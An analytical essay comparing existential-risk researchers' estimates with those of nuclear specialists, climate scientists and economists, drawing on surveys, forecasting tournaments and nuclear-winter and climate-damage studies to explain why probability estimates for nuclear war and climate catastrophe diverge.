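Surveys show no consistent gap between existential-risk researchers' and nuclear specialists' estimates of the risk of nuclear war. On the few comparable figures, the two groups consider a war that kills a large part of humanity about equally likely. Estimates differ more on whether such a war could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, but members of both groups disagree among themselves about this.

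### War, and extinction given war

An estimate of extinction from nuclear war is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war ends in extinction. Suppose a nuclear strategist and an existential-risk researcher both put the chance of a major nuclear war this century at 20%. The researcher thinks one such war in 20 would end in extinction, and the strategist thinks one in 2,000 would:

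researcher: 20% × 5% = 1%

strategist: 20% × 0.05% = 0.01%.

Existential-risk researchers and nuclear specialists agree completely about how likely deterrence is to fail, but their estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of 100. A survey limited to the likelihood of war would show no disagreement between them.

Published estimates of extinction are closer together than this. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about 0.1%. The median estimate at the 2008 Oxford conference was 1% by 2100, ten times Ord's figure, even though it covered only extinction, a narrower outcome. Nuclear experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament fell between the two, at 0.55%, and the general existential-risk experts there gave similar estimates to the nuclear experts for both catastrophe and extinction. Whether existential-risk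 researchers appear more worried than nuclear specialists therefore depends on which researchers one chooses.

### What nuclear specialists have forecast

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, ran one of the best-known early surveys. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported answers from 85 of the 132 experts he approached. He excluded serving administration officials, tried to recruit from both the political right and left, and warned that this was not a scientific poll. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack somewhere in the world was 10% over five years and 20% over ten. The means were 16.4% and 29.2%.

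These estimates mostly reflected the risk of nuclear terrorism rather than nuclear war. Of the respondents, 79% thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack, and a single terrorist bomb could not cause extinction. Lugar had co-founded a programme to secure Soviet weapons and chose experts whose opinions he valued, so the sample may also have leaned towards people who shared his concerns. None of the respondents thought their country spent too much on preventing proliferation.

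No such attack happened in the following ten years, but the median forecast was an 80% chance of no attack, so this is only weak evidence against it. The four respondents who put the chance of an attack at 100% were wrong.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, a larger and more careful survey, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. They emailed 514 specialists, advertised through professional organisations, and asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. To qualify, experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Of the 171 who qualified, 110 completed the survey on risk.

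| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% |

The public gave a higher median than the experts. In a much smaller 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 11 nuclear experts and 23 interested laypeople gave almost the same chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 50 years, 29% and 30%. So working on nuclear weapons doesn't seem to make people more worried than the public, although the experts in 2024 were more worried than the superforecasters. The 2024 experts' years of experience were not significantly related to their forecasts. This is slight evidence against a strong exposure effect, though people whose views changed may have left the field.

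The 5% estimate is for a catastrophe, not extinction, and Williams and colleagues did not ask about anything worse than 10 million deaths. At a constant annual rate, 5% by 2045 becomes about 22% over a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would then require about one in 200 of these catastrophes to become existential. A nuclear specialist could accept the 5% and still think that share was one in 10, one in 10,000 or zero.

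Professional forecasters have given an annual risk of nuclear war similar to the nuclear experts'. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a team recruited by the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35% (Metaculus, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, 2022). The nuclear experts' 5% works out at about 0.25% a year. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a war could kill 10 million people without being full-scale, and the Metaculus team was forecasting during a crisis.

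In November and December 2025, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, ran the newest large survey, of 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries. The think tank asked them what they expected to happen rather than how likely they thought it was. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report that 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years, down from 48% a year earlier. The 22% is a share of people, not a probability, so it can't be compared with the nuclear experts' 5%. The fall could come from many people's estimates moving from just above 50% to just below it, or from different people answering.

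### Why individual forecasts differ so widely

Group medians hide large differences between individuals. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another American think tank, held three one-day workshops on imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025, *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*). The 36 participants included nuclear policy experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of escalation through five further thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

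Small differences at each step multiply. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance puts the chance of reaching the last one at 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% puts it at 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. Participants could also let a crisis skip steps, which widened the range further. For one of the China scenarios, their estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Kwong and colleagues deliberately invited people with varied views, but doubt that differences between the smallest estimates mean much.

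How a forecaster divides up the possibilities can have a similar effect. A nuclear specialist and a co-author, signing as Peter and Josh, made this point in an online exchange about a forecast by the group Samotsvety. Suppose a nuclear weapon has exploded in Ukraine and a forecaster has no idea what will follow. If the forecaster treats "contained" and "not contained" as equally likely, a large war gets a 50% chance. If they instead list five ways the fighting might stay contained and count a large war as a sixth equally likely outcome, its chance falls to 17%. They could make the figure as low as they liked by lengthening the list.

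Kwong's team found no relationship between participants' area of expertise and their estimates. With only 36 participants and such varied answers, the team would have missed any difference that wasn't huge. But the result fits the other surveys, in which people's professions were also a poor guide to how likely they thought nuclear war was.

Most participants also thought a nuclear war could stay limited. In about two thirds of cases, their figures implied that fighting was most likely to stop after an adversary's first use, less likely to stop after American use, and least likely to reach an American state. On this view, most nuclear wars would be far too small to threaten human survival.

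### Nuclear winter

Blast, fire and radiation would kill people mainly in and around the countries at war. A nuclear war would need a global effect to threaten everyone, and the leading candidate is nuclear winter. Some of the soot from burning cities could reach the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. It would then block sunlight for years and cause crops to fail far from the fighting.

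In 2007 the climate scientist Alan Robock and two colleagues modelled a war in which the United States and Russia put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their model, the planet's surface cooled by 7–8°C on average for several years. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated that famine after such a war could kill more than five billion people, and that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion.

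The main dispute is over how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan and concluded that significant global cooling was very unlikely. Robock's team replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too early. The famine estimates depend on further assumptions, such as how much countries would cut food trade. David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies food supply after disasters, argues that people could greatly reduce the death toll by producing food that needs little sunlight.

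Someone can accept the highest of these estimates and still think extinction very unlikely. Five billion deaths would leave at least a billion people alive, and even a disaster that killed 99% of today's population would leave about 80 million. Ord, who takes nuclear winter seriously, points out that New Zealand and south-eastern Australia might escape both the bombs and the worst of the cooling. Humanity would go extinct only if the people in every such refuge also died out. A permanent collapse could happen more easily, because the survivors would only have to be unable to rebuild, but its probability is harder to estimate because climate models don't cover whether societies recover.

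Disagreement about soot therefore can't easily produce a hundredfold disagreement about extinction. Suppose one person thinks a major war would have a 90% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, and another thinks the chance is 10%. If both think 1% of such winters would end in extinction, and that extinction could happen no other way, their estimates of extinction given war are 0.9% and 0.1%, which differ by a factor of nine. To differ by a factor of 100, they would also have to disagree about how likely humanity would be to survive the winter.

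Some specialists deny outright that nuclear war is an existential risk. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), Scouras, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, writes that it "is not an existential risk as is sometimes carelessly claimed", but also that its consequences are highly uncertain and that nuclear winter might add to the deaths. That uncertainty makes a flat denial hard to defend. Someone who accepts it can still think extinction very unlikely, but a chance of one in 1,000 given a major war would be hard to rule out.

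### Opposite reasons for joining the field

Some people enter the nuclear field to make deterrence work, and others to abolish the weapons. Lugar's respondents included Siegfried Hecker, who had directed Los Alamos, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime bomb project and campaigned for decades against nuclear weapons. If people who fear nuclear war become campaigners and people who trust deterrence become defence planners, this selection should widen the range of opinion in the field without moving its average much.

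The 2024 survey offers a test, because on each disputed issue participants chose which of three statements was closest to their own view. The table compares experts who chose opposing statements.

| More worried or anti-nuclear view | Median | Opposing view | Median | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push for total disarmament now | 5.5% | Total disarmament should not be an ultimate goal | 4% | 1.4 |
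| Deterrence is inherently fragile | 3% | Deterrence can be robust | 2% | 1.5 |
| Escalation after a nuclear strike is very likely | 5.5% | Escalation can be prevented | 3% | 1.9 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and none is statistically significant. Experts at the upper quartile of the whole group gave odds about 22 times as high as those at the lower quartile, so these beliefs account for little of the disagreement. Both deterrence camps are below the overall median of 5%, so the most worried group must have been the people in the middle, who thought that deterrence could work but that present communications and control systems were too fallible.

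The differences may be small partly because support for disarmament doesn't depend only on the size of the risk. A campaigner may find even a 2% chance of killing 10 million people intolerable, while a supporter of deterrence may put the chance at 10% and believe it would be higher without nuclear weapons. The sample also came mainly from universities and think tanks, with few people from government, so it is a weak test of how military planners differ from campaigners. People affiliated with government tended to give lower forecasts and people at advocacy organisations higher ones, but again not significantly.

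Surveys about AI usually count the most worried people as a separate group of risk specialists, while nuclear surveys include many of their counterparts in the expert sample. Selection could therefore be equally strong in both fields but produce a visible gap only in AI. If researchers surveyed nuclear abolitionists and weapons designers separately, a gap might appear in the nuclear field too.

### Whether classified information matters

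Former officials may have read intelligence reports, war plans and records of false alarms that academics have never seen. None of these surveys shows whether that information changes their estimates. Many of Lugar's respondents had held senior posts, but he promised not to attribute individual answers and didn't publish separate results for former officials. Several participants in the Carnegie workshops had high-level government or military experience, but Kwong's team compared them by area of expertise, not by access to secret information. Government affiliates tended to give lower forecasts in 2024, which could reflect secret information, selection or chance.

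Individual specialists have given very different estimates. In 2007 Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb and long advised the American government, told Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was about 20%. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog by arms-control specialists, noted that this would compound to nearly 90% over ten years. The blogger's own estimate was about a tenth of Garwin's.

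An American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022 also gave a high figure, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Kwong and colleagues cite. It put the chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The Metaculus team's figure for that year was only 0.35%, but it was for full-scale nuclear war rather than any nuclear use, and it didn't depend on a condition. The Russians withdrew from the city in November without being surrounded, so nobody could check the assessment.

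Secret information would probably affect estimates of war more than estimates of extinction given war, because most of the climate research is public. Target lists are an exception, because the amount of soot depends on how many cities burn, and only a few officials know how many cities each country plans to hit. Researchers could test whether secret information matters by asking retired officials and academics for the two probabilities separately and recording what kinds of classified material each person had seen.

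## Climate change: where the existential-risk community gives low estimates

Prominent existential-risk researchers put the chance that climate change permanently ruins humanity's future, through extinction or a collapse with no recovery, at about 1 in 1,000 or less. Climate scientists often warn of catastrophe, but they have mostly forecast temperatures and severe damage. The published results of the main surveys of climate scientists include no probability for extinction or unrecoverable collapse. It is therefore unknown whether the wider field is more worried about these outcomes than the risk specialists are, which would be the reverse of the gap in AI.

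### What climate scientists expect

In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed scientists who assess the causes and extent of warming for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Scimex's *Nearly two-thirds of surveyed climate experts foresee at least 3°C warming* summarizes the main results. In 2024 the Guardian's Damian Carrington contacted every lead author or review editor of an IPCC report since 2018 whom he could reach, and almost half replied, according to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024). *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) is a peer-reviewed survey of IPCC authors.

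| Survey | Invited | Answered | Warming expected by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 2021 | 233 | 92 (39%) | 60% expected at least 3°C |
| The Guardian, 2024 | 843 | 380 (45%) | 77% expected at least 2.5°C, and almost half at least 3°C |
| Wynes and colleagues, 2024 | – | 211 | 86% expected more than 2°C, and the median was 2.7°C |

The 77% figure comes from Common Dreams, and the figures in the last row come from AGCanada. The *Nature* and Guardian surveys had response rates about four times the rate AI Impacts got from machine learning authors in 2024, so non-response is less of a concern here. The most anxious scientists may still have been the most likely to reply.

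In the *Nature* survey, 82% of respondents said they would see "catastrophic impacts of climate change" in their lifetime, according to Village (2022), an Irish magazine. Just under half had reconsidered major decisions such as where to live or whether to have children. One South African scientist, speaking to the Guardian, predicted a "semi-dystopian future" for people in poorer countries.

None of these answers implies that the respondent believes humanity will die out. The 82% is a share of respondents, each of whom could decide what counted as catastrophic. Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* describes how changing rainfall threatens the water supply of Medellín, the home city of the climate scientist Paola Arias. A city running out of water would be a catastrophe for millions of people but add almost nothing to the risk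 of extinction. Peter Cox, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, told the Guardian that climate change is already dangerous but that passing 2°C would not be "game over".

Asking a few scientists what their colleagues believe about extinction would be a poor substitute for a survey. Wynes and colleagues found that respondents' own forecasts correlated strongly with the forecasts they expected from their peers. People with extreme views apparently overestimate how many colleagues share them.

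### Economists and climate scientists on large losses

Some surveys that asked for probabilities of very large economic losses show that disciplines outside the existential-risk community can also disagree sharply with each other. For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about the economic damage warming might do. The natural scientists gave much higher odds of severe damage than the mainstream economists did, and Nordhaus called the difference enormous.

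Nineteen people are too few to show how far apart the two professions were, but existential-risk researchers can't have caused the disagreement, because their field hardly existed at the time. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kelman*, date most systematic academic work on human extinction from the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World*.

*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) reports a far larger survey, which found a smaller difference. In 2016, Pindyck emailed 6,833 people who had written highly cited publications on climate change. About 1,000 replied, and he used 534 of the responses after removing incomplete, nonsensical and extreme ones. He asked respondents to assume that governments would take no further steps to cut emissions, and that without climate change the world economy would grow by 2% a year. They then gave the probability that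 climate change would make world GDP in 2066 at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% lower than it would otherwise have been.

Pindyck fitted curves to all the answers together. The curves gave about a 26% chance of losing at least 20% of GDP, which some economists would call catastrophic, and a 3% to 12% chance of losing at least half, depending on the type of curve.

On average, economists put the most likely loss in 2066 at 8.6%, and climate scientists put it at 12.1%. For 2150, the averages were 29% and 31.5%. Pindyck also used each person's answers to calculate a social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. It averaged $174 for the economists and $316 for the climate scientists. But when he fitted one curve to each profession instead of one to each person, the economists' figure could be lower than the climate scientists' figure, about the same, or higher,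 depending on how much weight the curve gave to the worst outcomes.

These probabilities may be too high. Pindyck suspected that people with strong views were more likely to reply, and that some might have exaggerated to influence policy. Random error also raises the average, because an estimate of a small probability can be too high by more than it can be too low. Respondents who were more confident in their answers tended to give lower probabilities of extreme losses, though their confidence doesn't prove they knew more.

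Economists may have moved closer to climate scientists since then. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, has repeatedly surveyed economists who publish on climate change. *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* reports that the 738 economists who answered the institute's latest survey were more alarmed than respondents five years earlier.

Even the worst loss in Pindyck's questionnaire, a catastrophe by economists' standards, is far from human extinction. At 2% growth a year, the world economy would be 2.7 times as large in 2066 as in 2016. A 20% loss would reduce that to 2.2 times, and a 50% loss to about 1.3 times. A respondent could therefore think a 50% loss quite likely and still expect the world to produce more in 2066 than it did in 2016, though averages like these can hide famine in poor countries.

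### From warming to extinction

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. He gave the same figure for nuclear war and about 1 in 10 for AI. He knew of no way that warming would kill everyone, but thought the science too uncertain to rule one out.

Ord has since become less worried. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he argues that the risk is falling because countries have made progress on emissions and scientists now understand climate sensitivity better. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and a narrower range of estimates for it makes extreme warming less likely.

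A reader of *The Precipice Revisited* objected in a comment that the IPCC now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, about a degree lower for some kinds of global harm. If the world warms less but each degree does more damage, the two changes could cancel out. This is a fair objection to the claim that climate damage in general is falling. It matters less for extinction, because the IPCC's categories cover harms such as extreme weather and the loss of ecosystems, which could be very severe without threatening human survival.

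The political philosopher John Halstead gives a much lower estimate than Ord. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* quotes his best guess that the risk from indirect effects is about 1 in 100,000, and his remark that he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. Nineteen experts vetted Halstead's full report.

Halstead (2022), in *Climate change & longtermism*, questions each step of the argument that emissions could lead to extinction. He thinks warming of more than 6°C is less likely than researchers used to believe, and that it would hurt the poorest countries badly but wouldn't destroy farming worldwide. Tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, could do further damage, but not enough to kill everyone. He adds that people already live in places whose average temperatures differ by about 15°C, and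 that our hominid ancestors survived when the world was about 4°C warmer than now.

Our ancestors' survival of past climate changes is better evidence against extinction than against a permanent collapse. Small bands of hunters could move when the climate changed, and they had no harvests, ports or power grids to lose. Large farming societies have existed only in the fairly stable climate of the past 12,000 years, so we can't tell from the distant past how well they would cope with rapid warming.

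80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and ranks global problems, guesses in its *Climate change problem profile* that climate change adds at most about 1 in 1,000 to other existential risks. A commenter on the profile writes that essentially no serious researcher sees a significant chance of extinction from the direct effects of warming. Most of the remaining disagreement is about indirect routes, such as a food crisis that leads to nuclear war.

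Ord's and Halstead's estimates differ by a factor of 100, but they could come from modest disagreements. Suppose someone gives extreme warming a 5% chance, a global food crisis a 10% chance if that happens, a worldwide collapse a 10% chance after the food crisis, and a failure ever to recover a 2% chance after the collapse:

5% × 10% × 10% × 2% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

Someone who thinks each step three times as likely gets

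15% × 30% × 30% × 6% ≈ 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,200.

These steps are only an illustration, and neither Ord nor Halstead used these numbers. A climatologist's expertise would mainly cover the first step. *Eliciting Information from Experts on the Likelihood of Rapid Climate Change* describes an attempt to get probabilities for abrupt physical changes from scientists chosen for their knowledge of the climate. The later steps also depend on farming, trade, war and the ability of survivors to rebuild, and no single discipline studies them all.

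The table sets the available estimates beside the outcomes they are for.

| Source | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* survey, 2021 | "Catastrophic impacts" in the respondent's lifetime, with no fixed threshold | 82% of respondents expected them |
| Pindyck's survey, 2016 | World GDP in 2066 at least 20% lower than without climate change | 26% probability |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 0.1% probability |
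| Halstead, 2022 | Existential catastrophe through indirect effects | 0.001% probability |

One person could agree with every row.

### The dispute over worst cases

Some risk specialists think no one knows enough to support estimates like Ord's and Halstead's. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction from climate change is "dangerously underexplored". Luke Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his ten co-authors include several leading climate scientists. Part of the existential-risk community therefore sides with the more worried scientists.

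Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. They call warming of 3°C or more by 2100 "extreme climate change". Almost half of the Guardian's respondents expected warming that high, but Kemp and colleagues say researchers have concentrated on lower temperatures, partly because governments set targets of 1.5°C and 2°C and partly because climate scientists try not to sound alarmist. In one review they cite, only 9% of 2,143 papers on climate and health discussed extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict.

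Kemp and colleagues are concerned largely because of how quickly harm could grow and spread. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. With fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. They worry that such pressures could combine with wars or financial crises, or leave humanity unable to recover from a separate disaster. They give no probability of extinction, so their argument is compatible with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000.

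Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study catastrophes but think the field already gives them too much attention. The highest-emission pathways account for about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts, although they say experts now widely consider these pathways implausible. On a more plausible path, the world would warm by 2.1–3.5°C by 2100 and lose roughly 2–15% of GDP. Even in a pessimistic economic scenario, income per person would more than double in most countries. They also warn that fear of disaster can lead to cruel policies, as when overpopulation predictions made in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation.

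Kemp, Xu and colleagues point out in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that using a high-emission scenario isn't the same as studying a catastrophe. Researchers might use one to estimate crop yields without studying how governments would respond to food shortages. This distinction resolves part of the dispute, because researchers can overuse extreme emissions scenarios and still neglect extreme consequences. Kemp and colleagues concede that such high emissions look unlikely, but note that the climate could respond more strongly to emissions than expected, and that even moderate warming could be catastrophic for fragile societies.

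They also offer a calculation. Disaster could arise at any of five layers, which are emissions, the planet's response, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies and people's reactions. If each independently has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

The chance of catastrophe is 4.9% only if a failure at one layer is enough to cause it. If all five had to fail, the chance would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The true figure must lie between these, since a society might survive severe warming if it is sturdy, or mild warming even if it is fragile. Kemp and colleagues add that the layers aren't independent. If failures tend to happen together, the chance of at least one falls below 4.9%, while the chance of all five rises. The calculation shows that small risks can add up, but it can't support a 5% estimate of global catastrophe,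 let alone extinction.

### Alarm about everything, or only about some things

Ord gives climate change a hundredth of the probability he gives AI, and Halstead argues over hundreds of pages that it is very unlikely to end humanity. They reached these views despite the subject's frightening predictions, intense media coverage and thousands of worried experts. This counts against the crudest version of the alarmism explanation, in which specialists treat every serious danger as a likely cause of extinction.

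Existential-risk specialists could overestimate every risk by a similar factor and still give low figures for climate change, if the true risk is even lower. To test this, surveyors would need to ask climate scientists the same question. If the median climate scientist put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 100, Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would be about a tenth of theirs, reversing the gap seen for AI. If the median were 1 in 100,000, his estimate would be 100 times as high, and the gap would be in the same direction as for AI. The second result is quite possible, because few scientists argue that climate change would directly cause extinction.

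In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people who gave high estimates for one of AI, pathogens and nuclear war tended to give high estimates for the others, but nobody knows whether this pattern extends to climate change. It could do so even if everyone's climate estimates were low. For instance, the people most worried about AI might give 1 in 500 and the least worried 1 in 50,000.

Nearly all the evidence on climate change is public, so private information can't explain much about climate estimates. Halstead's conclusion shows that long study of the subject doesn't always lead to alarm, but without knowing what he believed beforehand, we can't tell whether the research lowered his estimate.

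A less flattering explanation is that people selected for their concern about AI and pandemics play down a rival cause. People who think climate change is the most likely way for civilisation to end can join the large environmental movement instead, so the existential-risk community may attract few of them. Its members also compete for donors and recruits, and a low estimate for climate change makes work on AI look more valuable.

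The available evidence suggests that people discount the importance of climate change more than its probability. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* thought a 0.01% risk would be worth worrying about if the risk from AI weren't several orders of magnitude higher. The commenter accepted that figure, which is ten times Halstead's best guess, and still put climate change aside. One comment is weak evidence about a community, but the reasoning is coherent, since a person can work on only so many problems.

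Bias in the estimates themselves is harder to detect. In the same lecture, Ord revised his view of the risk from nuclear war upwards and from climate change downwards, and he publicly explained both changes. That is consistent with following the evidence, but a one-sided search for arguments can also produce good reasons. If bias were important, AI specialists should give lower climate estimates than equally well-read specialists in nuclear war or food security. Kemp and colleagues' greater concern fits that prediction, though people who already feared climate change may have been more likely to study it.
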